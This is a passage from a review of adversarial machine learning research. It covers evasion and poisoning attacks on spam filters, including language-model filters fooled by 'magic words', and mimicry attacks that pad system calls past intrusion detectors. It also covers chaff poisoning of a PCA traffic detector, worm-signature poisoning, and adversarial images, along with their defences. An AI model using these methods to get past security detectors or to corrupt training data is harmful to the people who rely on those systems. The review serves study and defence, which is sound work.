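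Jonker and colleagues assumed that the victim marks every attack email as spam, or that the filter automatically learns from its own decisions. To affect an election, the attacker would also have to know whom to target, and the voters would have to ignore the missing passwords. The researchers did not test the attack on Gmail because they were afraid of blocking email from real elections.

Good words remain a problem for more recent filters. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) reviews tests on naive Bayes filters and support vector machines in which adding or replacing words reduced accuracy considerably, while splitting words or disguising their spelling had little effect. This fits Graham's point that a retrained filter soon treats misspellings as evidence of spam.

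*An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam*, also from 2025, tests filters built on two language models, which the researchers trained further on three collections of email and text messages. They first found "magic words" that fooled a support vector machine, then added those words to spam aimed at the language models. Like Graham-Cumming in 2004, they used one filter to find words that might beat another, but their attacker needs no answers from the target filter. They warn that even filters based on advanced models are not immune to such words.

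Their poisoning test is less informative. They trained a filter on one collection, such as messages from a linguistics mailing list, and tested it on another, such as the Enron emails. This measures how well the filter handles unfamiliar mail, but no one chose the training messages to cause errors. The SpamBayes results don't show how much poisoning a language-model filter can tolerate either, because the dictionary attack relies on the filter scoring each word separately. A language model interprets words in context, so a list of 90,000 unrelated words might teach it only to recognise long lists. To find out, researchers would have to add spam chosen to cause errors to the model's training data and vary the amount, as Nelson and colleagues did with SpamBayes.

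## Experiments on intrusion detection

Most learned intrusion detectors are either anomaly detectors, which flag departures from normal behaviour, or signature generators. A signature generator collects suspicious traffic, finds what the samples have in common, and writes a rule that blocks anything similar. Attackers can poison it more directly than an anomaly detector, because it is designed to learn from their traffic.

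### Mimicry attacks

In 2002 two groups independently showed that an intruder could hide from detectors that watch system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to do things such as open a file or send data. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, attacked a research detector called pH. They chose it mainly because it was the only one whose full source code they could get.

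During training, pH records every run of six consecutive calls that a program makes. If the program later makes a run of six that is not on record, pH counts a mismatch, alerts the administrator and slows the program down. The delay for each call is 2ᵐ time units, where m is the number of mismatches in the last 128 calls, so ten mismatches cause a delay of 1,024 units. Many intrusions cause mismatches. A mail program, for example, would not normally write to a file, open a network port and start a copy of itself in quick succession.

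Wagner and Soto assumed that the attacker has already taken control of a program through a bug. Many bugs let an intruder in without causing any system calls, so pH can detect only what the intruder does next. Wagner and Soto also assumed that the attacker knows how pH works and can predict most of its record, because software with the same settings behaves similarly on different machines.

The attack pads the intruder's system calls with harmless ones. Suppose a simpler detector records pairs of consecutive calls, and during training the program always repeated the cycle open, read, write, close. If the intruder opens a file and immediately writes to it, the detector raises an alarm, because "open, write" never occurred in training. "Open, read, write" raises no alarm, because "open, read" and "read, write" are both familiar. If the intruder asks to read zero bytes, the extra call does nothing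 and the write still changes the file.

Wagner and Soto found that an intruder can make nearly every system call harmless, often by giving it an invalid argument such as the name of a file that does not exist. The call fails, but every detector they knew of ignored failures. Almost all of them also ignored arguments, so opening the password file looked the same as opening any other file.

They turned the search for padding into a problem that a computer can solve. Write A for the set of call sequences that raise no alarm, and M for the set of sequences that achieve the intruder's aim. A mimicry attack exists if some sequence belongs to both. If the aim requires the calls c₁, c₂, …, cₙ in that order, and N is the set of calls that the intruder can make harmless, then M contains every sequence of the form

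N\* c₁ N\* c₂ N\* … N\* cₙ N\*,

where N\* means any number of harmless calls, including none. To decide whether the next call is normal, pH needs to know only the previous five, so a program can represent A as a map of states with arrows between them. Searching the two sets together took less than a second.

Wagner and Soto trained pH on a file server by running hundreds of large downloads over two days. They then took an existing attack script whose 15 system calls broke out of a restricted directory and gave the intruder a command shell. pH detected the original script, and the search showed that no amount of padding could hide it, because three of its calls were unreachable from anything the server normally did. They therefore wrote an eight-call version that added a secret administrator account to the password file instead of opening a shell. After a few hours with the search program,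 they had a sequence of about 135 calls that did this without a mismatch, so even the strictest alarm setting would not have caught it.

They ran the sequence through stide, a related detector with a stricter test, which also found no mismatches, but they did not turn it into a working attack. The experiment covered one attack script, one server program and one Linux configuration, and did not test how well an attacker could predict the record on someone else's machine. This shows that pH had a serious weakness, but not how often real intruders could have used it.

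Tan, Killourhy and Maxion (2002) used a different method in *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits*. Wagner and Soto write that Tan and colleagues showed how attackers could make a detector miss their attacks, and that the two groups' results agree. Any detector that compares only short runs of calls can miss a sequence that is new as a whole if every short run in it is familiar.

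Wagner and Soto recommended that detectors examine arguments and failed calls, and keep the record of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible. A smaller record usually causes more false alarms, because it defines normal behaviour more narrowly. Later researchers built detectors that model the arguments. Others checked return addresses, which show where in a program a call came from, but those detectors also proved vulnerable to mimicry attacks.

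### An altered attack still has to work

In 2006 Fogla and Lee described "polymorphic blending" attacks, which encrypt hostile traffic so that a detector cannot distinguish it from harmless traffic (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, *ANTIDOTE*, 2009). Suppose a detector models how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in normal packets. An attacker can choose an encryption that turns the most common bytes of the attack into the most common bytes of normal traffic, then add padding to correct the remaining differences. But the packet must also carry the code that decrypts the attack on the victim's machine, and that code must arrive unencrypted.

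This kind of constraint makes network data harder to alter than images. A photograph is still a photograph after slight changes to a few pixels, but changing a few bytes in a packet may make the receiving program reject it or stop the attack inside from working. Features also depend on each other. In the Abilene network, traffic between two sites crossed 4.5 links on average, so an attacker who sent more of it raised several of the detector's measurements at once. A researcher who edits those measurements directly, one at a time, may find an evasion that no real traffic could produce.

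Wagner and Soto's method respects the constraint, because it searches only for sequences that still achieve the intruder's aim. Their results suggest that the constraint limits attackers less than one might expect. The intruder had to give up the command shell, but could still do harm in many other ways and had a nearly unlimited choice of harmless calls to insert between the harmful ones.

Traffic that evades an intrusion detector must still carry out its attack, just as spam that evades a filter must still make its sales pitch. Both requirements limit poisoning much less than evasion, because data sent only to mislead a learner does not have to do anything else.

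### Poisoning signature generators

Polygraph learns to recognise worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. It has several learners, and Newsome, Karp and Song designed different attacks for them in 2006. One learner finds the features that all the worm samples share and blocks only traffic that has every one of them. The red herring attack exploits this learner's tendency to fit its samples too closely. The worm carries irrelevant features at first, then drops them once the learner's rule requires them. If the samples share two features that the worm needs and ten that it does not, the rule requires all twelve, so the worm gets through by dropping one. Each time Polygraph retrains on the new samples, the worm can drop another, until all ten are gone.

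Newsome and colleagues attacked another of Polygraph's learners, which resembles naive Bayes, using what Huang and colleagues call a "correlated outlier" attack. The worm carries features of ordinary traffic, so Polygraph learns to treat them as evidence of a worm and blocks harmless traffic that contains them. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes later used words in much the same way.

Also in 2006, Perdisci and colleagues had the worm send decoy traffic along with its real copies. When the decoys end up among the suspicious samples, Polygraph has trouble finding the features that the real copies share.

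Autograph, the program that Chung and Mok attacked, first identifies infected machines by their behaviour, especially whether they scan the network for other machines. It then derives blocking rules from the traffic those machines send. In Chung and Mok's "allergy" attack, the attacker's machine therefore scans the network to pass as infected, then sends traffic that imitates legitimate traffic.

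Unlike most spammers, this attacker can choose the labels of the training examples, because Autograph treats all later traffic from a scanning machine as hostile. A defender could test each new rule on a sample of ordinary traffic before using it, much as RONI tests emails. The test would probably miss a rule aimed at traffic too rare to appear in the sample, as with focused attacks on spam filters.

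### A detector for a whole network

The Berkeley group that attacked SpamBayes also ran detailed poisoning experiments on an anomaly detector, which Lakhina, Crovella and Diot had proposed in 2004 for detecting unusual volumes of traffic across a large network. A denial-of-service attack can cause such volumes by flooding a victim with traffic so that nobody else can reach it. Nelson (2010) describes the experiments at length in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*.

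The Abilene network joined 12 sites with 15 links. Every five minutes, the detector reads the volume of traffic in each direction on every link and on the connections where traffic enters and leaves each site, for a total of 54 measurements. The operator wants to know the size of each flow (all the traffic from one site to another) but can see only the links, where many flows mix.

A few patterns account for most of the changes in these 54 numbers, and principal component analysis (PCA) finds them. It looks for the direction in the 54-dimensional space along which the measurements vary most, then for the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. In Abilene, four directions captured most of the variation. Write x for a new set of measurements, c for the average set, and P(x − c) for the part of the deviation that lies along the four directions. The rest is called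 the residual, and the detector raises an alarm if

‖(x − c) − P(x − c)‖² > Q,

where Q is a threshold that it calculates from the training data.

PCA is vulnerable because it treats whatever varies most as normal. In a network with two links, traffic on link A might rise and fall during the day while traffic on link B stays constant. All the variation then lies in one direction, along A. A flood that adds 10 units to B is at right angles to that direction, so its squared residual is 100. If an attacker spends the training week sending extra traffic on B that rises and falls with A by the same amount, the direction of greatest variation turns by 45 degrees, halfway between A and B. Leaving aside the change in the averages, the same flood now has a squared residual of only 50, so a detector with a threshold of 60 would miss it.

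### Poisoning in a single week

Nelson's attacker controls a router, or some customers' machines, at one site. For a week, the attacker sends extra traffic, called chaff, along the flow they plan to flood the following week. Its timing matters because the attacker wants to add as much variation as possible with as little chaff as possible.

Suppose the volume of a flow alternates between 90 and 110, which gives a variance of 100, and the attacker adds 20 units of chaff half of the time, which raises the average volume by 10%. If the attacker chooses the times at random, the variance rises to 200. If the attacker adds the chaff only when the volume is 110, the volume alternates between 90 and 130 and the variance rises to 400, so the same amount of chaff adds three times as much variance.

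Nelson compared three attackers. One knows nothing about the traffic and adds chaff at random. Another can see the volume on their own link and adds more chaff the further it is above average. A third knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere. Nobody could know that much in practice, but the third attacker gives an idea of how much damage this type of poisoning can do. Nelson calculated, under some simplifying assumptions, that this attacker should put all the chaff on the flow they intend to flood, even though a few huge flows dominate the network.

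The researchers trained the detector on one week of real Abilene measurements from August 2004 and tested it on the next. They simulated a flood on each of the 144 flows in each of the 2,016 five-minute periods of the test week. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. Only two flows, both between Chicago and Los Angeles, were very vulnerable, so an attacker's intended target was unlikely to be one of them.

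| What the attacker sees | Average extra traffic on the poisoned links | Floods missed |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | None | 3.67% |
| Their own link | 10% | 28% |
| All links, present and future | 10% | 38% |
| All links, present and future | 30% | About 90% |

An attacker who saw only one link thus did nearly three-quarters as well as one who saw everything. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues had found a similar increase, from 4% to 24% with 10% chaff, in a preliminary report, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008). They also found that using more principal components did not protect the detector.

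Rubinstein and colleagues note in the 2009 paper that an attacker with a 28% chance of success can try again. But each failed flood may alert the operator, so repeated attempts are less useful to an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

Choosing a better threshold would not have fixed the detector. A lower threshold catches more floods but causes more false alarms. Nelson measured this trade-off over all possible thresholds and found it much worse with 10% chaff. With 20%, the detector did little better than guessing.

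### Poisoning over several weeks

A sudden increase in traffic may attract attention, so the researchers also tested a slower method called "Boiling Frog", after the folk tale about a frog in gradually heated water. The attacker adds a little chaff in the first week and more each week after that, because the chaff the detector accepts one week makes it more tolerant after it retrains.

When traffic on the attacked links grew by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% of floods after three weeks, and at 15% a week it missed more than 70%. The detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff under the slower schedules. At 15% a week it rejected much more at first, but after about a month it had trained on so much chaff that the rejection rate fell to the same level.

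Nelson contrasts the 5% schedule with a single week of poisoning, which needs about 18% more traffic to make the detector miss half of the floods. But average traffic that grows by 5% each week is about 16% above its original level after three weeks, so the slow attack ends up needing nearly as much extra traffic. Its main advantage is that no week looks very different from the one before.

The single-week attacks used real measurements, but for the slow attacks the researchers generated artificial traffic with the same daily and weekly cycles every week, because the real traffic changed so much over six months that the PCA detector often worked badly from one week to the next even without an attacker. They argued that PCA should work best on steady traffic, so a successful attack there is strong evidence of a weakness. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how long the attack would take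 on a real network, where ordinary changes in traffic might hide the chaff or undo its effect.

### What a robust detector recovered

The researchers' defence, ANTIDOTE, replaces the statistics that chaff can easily distort. Ordinary PCA looks for the direction with the largest variance, which a few extreme measurements can greatly change. ANTIDOTE looks for the direction with the largest median absolute deviation (MAD). The MAD of a list of numbers is the median of their distances from the list's median.

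For the readings 8, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11 and 12, the standard deviation is 1.3 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 1. If an attacker changes the 12 to 100, the standard deviation rises to 34, but the MAD is still 1. An attacker has to control half of the readings to make the MAD as large as they like. Some aggregation rules in federated learning use medians for the same reason.

ANTIDOTE also uses a median to find the centre of the data. Finding the direction with the largest MAD exactly would take too long, so the program searches a grid of directions and repeatedly narrows the search around the best one. The researchers also changed the threshold, because the original formula assumed normally distributed residuals, and large residuals were much more common than a normal distribution would give. They again used medians to fit a distribution that allows for these large residuals.

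Against single-week poisoning, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as the PCA detector at any given level of chaff. With 10% chaff from an attacker who sees one link, ANTIDOTE would miss around 14% of floods, still several times the rate at which the PCA detector missed them without poisoning. With this much chaff, ANTIDOTE also kept a good balance between missed floods and false alarms. It did slightly worse than PCA without poisoning, but was already better with 5% chaff.

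The improvement was larger against slow poisoning. When traffic grew by 2% a week for ten weeks, the PCA detector missed more than half of the floods, while ANTIDOTE missed fewer than 20%. The attacker's success against PCA rose every week, but at 5% and 15% weekly growth, success against ANTIDOTE rose at first and then fell, because the growing chaff became easier to recognise and ANTIDOTE excluded more of it from training.

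These figures probably make ANTIDOTE look stronger than it was, because none of the three attackers had designed their chaff to defeat it. The attacker who saw the whole network did the most damage to PCA but the least to ANTIDOTE, and Nelson explains that this attacker's chaff was optimal only against PCA. An adaptive attack might have done better, perhaps by imitating random chaff. Random chaff remained effective because it shifted about half of the measurements by the same amount, which left two groups of data that ANTIDOTE could not easily tell apart.

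The 50% guarantee for the MAD also offers limited protection for network traffic, because it depends only on how many measurements are corrupt. Huang and colleagues distinguish attackers who fully control a few examples from attackers who can change every example by a limited amount. A spammer is usually the first type, but someone who adds chaff to a link is the second and can affect all 2,016 measurements in a week. The guarantee does not limit what this attacker can do with small changes to all of them.

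### How much the traffic data can support

The researchers chose the two test weeks because PCA had missed the fewest floods in them. This made the effect of poisoning easy to see, but also made the detector look better than it was over the full six months. In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues had examined a week of traffic from Abilene and from Geant, another backbone network, and found PCA difficult to tune in practice. Poisoning would have removed little protection from an operator who could not get the detector to work reliably.

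The floods were also artificial. All were the same size, whether the flow each replaced was normally huge or almost empty, which Nelson acknowledges is a disadvantage. This matters less for comparing PCA with ANTIDOTE, since both faced the same floods, than for predicting how many real attacks either would miss.

False alarms were also hard to measure, because nobody knew which of the unusual events in the Abilene data were real attacks. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each flow and counted a measurement as harmless only if it lay close to the curve. This excludes unusual but harmless traffic, which is the most likely to cause false alarms. The measured false-alarm rates for both detectors are therefore probably too low. Axelsson's figures show that even a small error in that rate can determine whether an operator can use a detector.

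Many other studies of network traffic used the same Abilene data, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than if each had used a different network. The data are from 2004, and the detector used only total volumes on 54 links. An attacker would have different things to change if the detector learned from the contents or timing of individual connections, so new experiments are needed to tell whether the 28% evasion rate and ANTIDOTE's improvement on it apply to such a system.

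## Experiments that alter images

Images became the standard material for studying evasion because they are much easier to alter than network traffic. However, some of the researchers who first used gradients for evasion were mainly interested in malicious documents.

### Following the gradient

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, considered classifiers that give each input a score and label it malicious if the score is above zero. Their attacker tries to lower the score as far as possible without changing the input by more than a distance d_max. The attacker uses the gradient to find the direction that lowers the score fastest, takes a small step in that direction and repeats. If a step goes beyond d_max, the attacker moves back to the edge of the permitted region.

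"Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time" (2013) first demonstrated its attack on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. It trained a support vector machine on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s, then altered a 3 until the classifier labelled it a 7. The altered image looked only slightly like a 7.

The main experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The detectors counted about 100 keywords that describe a file's structure. Removing a keyword can corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so the attacker could only increase the counts. With the false-positive rate set at 0.5%, adding five to ten keywords almost always got a malicious file past a linear detector. An attacker who had never seen the detector's training data and trained a substitute detector on 100 files did nearly as well. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018)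 describes this work as the first evidence that nonlinear malware detectors are vulnerable too.

Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade because their scores barely changed over large regions. The gradient there was close to zero, so the attack stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones. The attack now had a direction to follow and succeeded far more often.

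### Changes nobody can see

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, studied deep neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of simple calculations. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that produces that label:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l,

with every pixel value between 0 and 1. An exact solution is too hard to compute, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on the wrong label.

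"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reported that every image tested could be changed slightly so that a classifier mislabelled it. AlexNet, then a leading network for recognising photographs, labelled a random selection of altered photographs "ostrich". The average change over 64 examples was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Random noise did much less harm. A classifier still recognised 51% of digits under noise so strong that people could hardly read them, but it recognised none of the digits altered by a deliberately chosen change about one-sixteenth as large.

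Szegedy and colleagues also tested transfer. They trained three networks on MNIST, two on one half of the training images and one on the other half. Changes that always fooled one network fooled a network trained on the other half 5% to 8% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for random noise of the same size. When they increased the average change from 0.06 to 0.1, the transfer rates rose to between 22% and 50%, while noise still fooled the networks less than 3% of the time. An attacker who relies on transfer therefore has to make more visible changes.

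### Where the field began

The second paper drew far more attention. Biggio and Roli explain that Biggio's group wanted to evade detectors that had obvious adversaries, while Szegedy's group was studying what networks learn and expected that changing an image's label would require visibly changing the object or its background. It was much stranger for an excellent image classifier to fail on a photograph that looked unchanged than for a determined attacker to get past a malware detector, which would have surprised few people.

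Biggio and Roli point out that the field began well before 2014, the starting date given in many later papers. Dalvi and colleagues and Lowd and Meek had evaded linear spam filters a decade earlier, and Matsumoto and colleagues had fooled fingerprint readers with artificial fingers even before that. Biggio and Roli add that researchers on deep networks independently rediscovered substitute classifiers and iterated gradient attacks. Some of the overlooked work was their own, but they are right about the dates. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, accepted that most work on image defences had developed without close connections to the earlier research. Szegedy and colleagues' new finding was that imperceptible changes are enough to fool deep networks.

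### Why small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in extremely rare pockets scattered close to almost every ordinary image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simpler explanation. Take a linear classifier with n inputs and weights w₁ to wₙ, and suppose an attacker can change each input by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, they add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative. The score rises by

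ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average size of a weight. The limit on each pixel stays the same however large the image is, but the effect grows with the number of pixels.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. If the average weight has size 0.05 and the attacker can change each input by 8/255, the score shifts by

3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 ≈ 4.8.

This is enough to move a label's probability from 8% to 92% in a classifier that converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic formula. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the contributions would cancel. With equal-sized weights, the score would typically shift by only about 0.09, which is why noise of the same strength has so little effect.

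A deep network is not linear, but a linear formula approximates its loss J close to any given image:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η·∇J(x).

The same reasoning then gives the best change as

η = ε sign(∇J(x)).

Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method requires only one gradient calculation per image. On MNIST, where pixel values range from 0 (no ink) to 1 (full ink), changing pixels by ε = 0.25 caused a linear classifier to mislabel 99.9% of digits and a deeper network to mislabel 89.4%. People can still read digits altered this much.

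Some of Szegedy and colleagues' measurements support the linear explanation. A linear digit classifier failed at an average change of 0.062, and two small neural networks failed at 0.058 and 0.065, so depth did not explain their vulnerability. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity directly and found that an image and its altered version usually lie in regions where the network follows different linear formulas. The network was even less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The linear approximation is therefore wrong in detail, but the attack can still work because it only needs most of the signs to remain useful over a short distance.

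Good-word attacks on linear spam filters use the same arithmetic, but the spammer tries to change as few words as possible, so the best plan is to pick the words with the largest weights. If every weight in the example above had size 0.05, an attacker would have to switch about 96 inputs from 0 to 1 to shift the score by 4.8. If ten of the weights had size 0.5, switching those ten inputs would be enough. The attack on the linear PDF detector also worked this way. It added the keyword with the most useful weight until it reached the maximum count, then moved on to the next.

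The choice of defence also depends on whether the attacker is limited in how many features they can change or in how much they can change each one. Before 2010, researchers proposed spreading a spam filter's weights more evenly, so that a spammer would have to change more words. This doesn't help against an attacker who can change every pixel slightly, because the resulting change in the classifier's score, εmn, depends only on the total size of the weights for a given ε.

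### Taking many small steps

The fast method relies on the gradient at the original image, which may be misleading further away. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many small steps instead and recalculated the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip[xₜ + α sign(∇J(xₜ))].

Here α is the step size, and Clip keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. A variation moves the image towards the label that the network considers least likely for the original, which produces stranger mistakes, such as classifying a dog as an aeroplane.

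They then asked whether the changes would survive a camera. They altered photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, printed them, photographed the prints with a phone and gave the results to the network they had attacked. They used 102 random images for each attack, with changes of up to 16 brightness levels out of 255. The table shows how often the network's first choice was correct:

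| Attack | Unaltered image, photographed | Altered image, original file | Altered image, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Many steps | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Many steps towards the least likely label | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% |

The attack that worked best on the image files was the weakest after printing. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterated attacks depend on subtle combinations of pixel values, which the printer and camera destroy. The researchers had not tried to allow for this. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes an attack that uses the network's predictions on printed and photographed images to calculate the changes. In tests on 113 photographs of six printed images, the network gave no correct answers under many of the attack settings. Six images is a very small sample, but the result suggests that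 printing protected the network only because the earlier attacks were not designed for it.

### Attacking through a substitute

All these attacks use the network's gradient, which outsiders usually cannot see. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed how to attack a network without access to its gradient. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to MetaMind, an online service that trained a classifier automatically and returned only labels. They did not know what kind of network it had built.

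The attacker in their experiment starts with 150 other digits, gets labels for them from the service and trains a substitute network on those labels. The attacker then uses the substitute's gradients to alter each digit in a way that quickly changes the substitute's output. The altered digits are labeled and added to the collection, and the attacker trains the substitute again. Each round doubles the collection and concentrates the new queries where they reveal most about the decision boundary.

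After six rounds the substitute recognised only 81% of ordinary digits, compared with 95% for MetaMind's classifier. Even so, when Papernot and colleagues used the substitute to alter the 10,000 MNIST test digits by up to 0.3 per pixel, MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the results. They repeated the attack starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. The new substitute, trained on 6,400 labelled examples, was only 67% accurate, but MetaMind's classifier still mislabelled 78.72% of the images altered with it. A substitute doesn't have to be a good classifier as long as its gradients resemble the target's.

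The changes were much larger than the smallest ones Szegedy and colleagues had found, which helps to explain why so many transferred. The test was also narrower than an attack on a company's own product. Papernot and colleagues had similar success with models hosted by Amazon and Google, but *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service trained models on its users' own data and was separate from the company's ready-made image classifier.

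### Stickers on a stop sign

An attack on a real object has to work from different distances and angles, using changes that a printer can reproduce. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017) describes a method that minimises the classifier's average loss on the wrong label over many views of a sign, with a penalty for colours that do not print well. A mask confines the change to a few patches, so that it looks like graffiti or street art.

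The researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and tested it on a network that recognised 17 types of American road sign with 91% accuracy. The network labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 combinations of distance and angle. They also filmed the sign from a car approaching at up to 20 miles an hour. The network made the same mistake in 84.8% of the frames they sampled, but correctly labelled every frame of a clean sign.

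The researchers knew the network's parameters and cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. When they cropped less precisely, the rate of "Speed Limit 45" labels fell to 70% on average. A car would also need a detector, which has to find the sign in the whole scene before labelling it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, from the same year, reported that the stickers did not work on such systems. The sticker researchers replied that an improved version worked. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) proposes putting a sticker with small dots on the camera instead of the sign.

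### Training on attacks

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which the defender alters training images with an attack but keeps their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step method and reduced a network's error rate on one-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%.

That improvement did not necessarily extend to other attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that with large changes, networks trained on one-step attacks learned to handle those particular images and had no resistance to iterated ones. They proposed training against the worst change within the limit:

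minimise over θ the average of [the largest L(θ, x + δ, y) over all permitted δ].

Here θ is the network's parameters and L is its loss. The training program approximates the inner maximum with several gradient steps from a random starting point, then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the resulting image. With seven steps, the number used for colour photographs, each update takes roughly eight gradient calculations instead of one.

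To test whether the attack finds nearly the worst change, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The final losses were all similar. This makes it unlikely that another gradient attack would do much better, but it does not rule out a rare, much worse change.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 8/255 of its range. The network trained with the method labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% after a one-step attack and 45.8% after a 20-step attack. The same type of network labelled 95.2% of unaltered images correctly after ordinary training. They also found that robust networks must be larger, as a small network trained with the method assigned every image to the same class.

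By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues had improved on the 45.8%, reaching about 74% for the same size of change by using larger networks and synthetic training images. They projected that accuracy would level off at around 90% with further scaling.

### Defences that broke

Many other defences looked better than adversarial training until someone attacked them properly. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 that tests by Carlini, Wagner and Athalye showed to be less robust than first reported. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, attribute most such failures to defences that hide the gradient without removing the weakness. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value before classification. A very small change leaves the rounded image the same, so the gradient is zero and a standard attack has no direction to follow. An attacker who knows about the rounding can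 ignore it when calculating the gradient, or attack a substitute model.

An attack designed around the defence in this way is called an adaptive attack. Researchers now expect anyone who proposes a defence to test it against such attacks, because accuracy under a weak attack can greatly overstate a network's robustness. According to Gilmer and colleagues, if a defence seems to do better against an attacker who knows the whole network than against one who can only query it, the better-informed attacker's search has probably got stuck, since that attacker could always use the query-only attack instead.

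Kevin Eykholt, who had worked on the stop-sign stickers, and his colleagues think these expectations have become too one-sided. They argue that reviewers demand nearly perfect defences but accept attacks with implausible assumptions, and that after ten years nothing clearly works except additional training. Their main example is an attack published in 2023 on a model for detecting improper access to hospital records. Even the partial-knowledge version requires the attacker to know about nearly 25,000 record requests in a week. They estimate that a doctor working every day of that week would see 140.

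One recommendation is to defend the whole system, for instance by watching for the unusual queries that attackers send while they study a model. This could expose an attack like the one on MetaMind, which needed thousands of answers from the model. It would not stop someone who has a copy of the model or who trains a substitute on other data.

### A guarantee from random noise

Certified defences prove that no change below a certain size can alter the label, which rules out future attacks within that limit as well as known ones. Checking this exactly is usually impractical for a large network, so randomised smoothing changes the classifier instead. For each image, the defender makes many copies with random noise of standard deviation σ, classifies them all and takes the most common label.

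Suppose a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the winning label. If an attacker changes the image by r, the cloud of noisy copies moves by r too, but still overlaps heavily with the old cloud. In the worst case, the share with the winning label falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖r‖/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This stays above one half, so the label cannot change, as long as

‖r‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

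With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, the guaranteed radius is 0.32, and with p = 99% it is 0.58. The proof does not depend on how the network works, so it applies to networks of any size. The defender can only estimate p by sampling, which takes many classifications per image and leaves a small chance of error.

The radius limits the total length of the change, rather than the change to each pixel. Changing all 3,072 inputs of a small colour image by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74. Certifying a radius that large with σ = 0.25 would require all but about two in a trillion noisy copies to have the same label, and no defender could check that many. More noise increases the radius for a given p but makes the images harder to recognise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, who proved the bound in 2019, certified correct labels for 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5. A change of that length, spread evenly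 over an image with 150,000 inputs, alters each input by about a third of one brightness level.

### Is a small change the right test?

Most of this work assumes that the attacker receives a random image and can change each pixel only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attacker would have to make an undetectable change, and found no convincing example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but viewers will accept a cropped picture. A spammer who puts an advertisement in an image can design it from scratch. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every classifier.

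They also object to how researchers measure small changes. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel looks almost the same to a viewer, but can change many pixel values a lot. A limit on how much pixel values can change therefore excludes many changes that people would hardly notice.

One reply is that small changes are a minimal test, because an attacker who can make large changes can usually make small ones too. A classifier that fails against small changes will therefore also fail against the stronger attacker. Mądry and colleagues had taken a similar position a year earlier, calling robustness to well-defined attackers "an important stepping stone" towards fully resistant networks.

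The reply is sound for attackers who can edit an image file freely, but much weaker for others. A malware writer cannot adjust arbitrary features by tiny amounts, and fine changes to a road sign may not survive the camera. Passing the test also proves little about larger changes. Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier was trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and its accuracy dropped sharply just above that limit.

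Adversarial training is meant to help classifiers resist tiny changes to images, but it raised the error rate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 4.8% to 12.7%. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that a stop-sign classifier should make more mistakes on unaltered signs to resist changes that nobody may ever make.

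## Experiments that corrupt training data

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov also used MNIST digits to measure how much damage a single poisoned training example can do. They had a computer search for the most harmful example, whereas the dictionary attack on SpamBayes had relied on an insight into how that filter counts words.

### One poisoned digit

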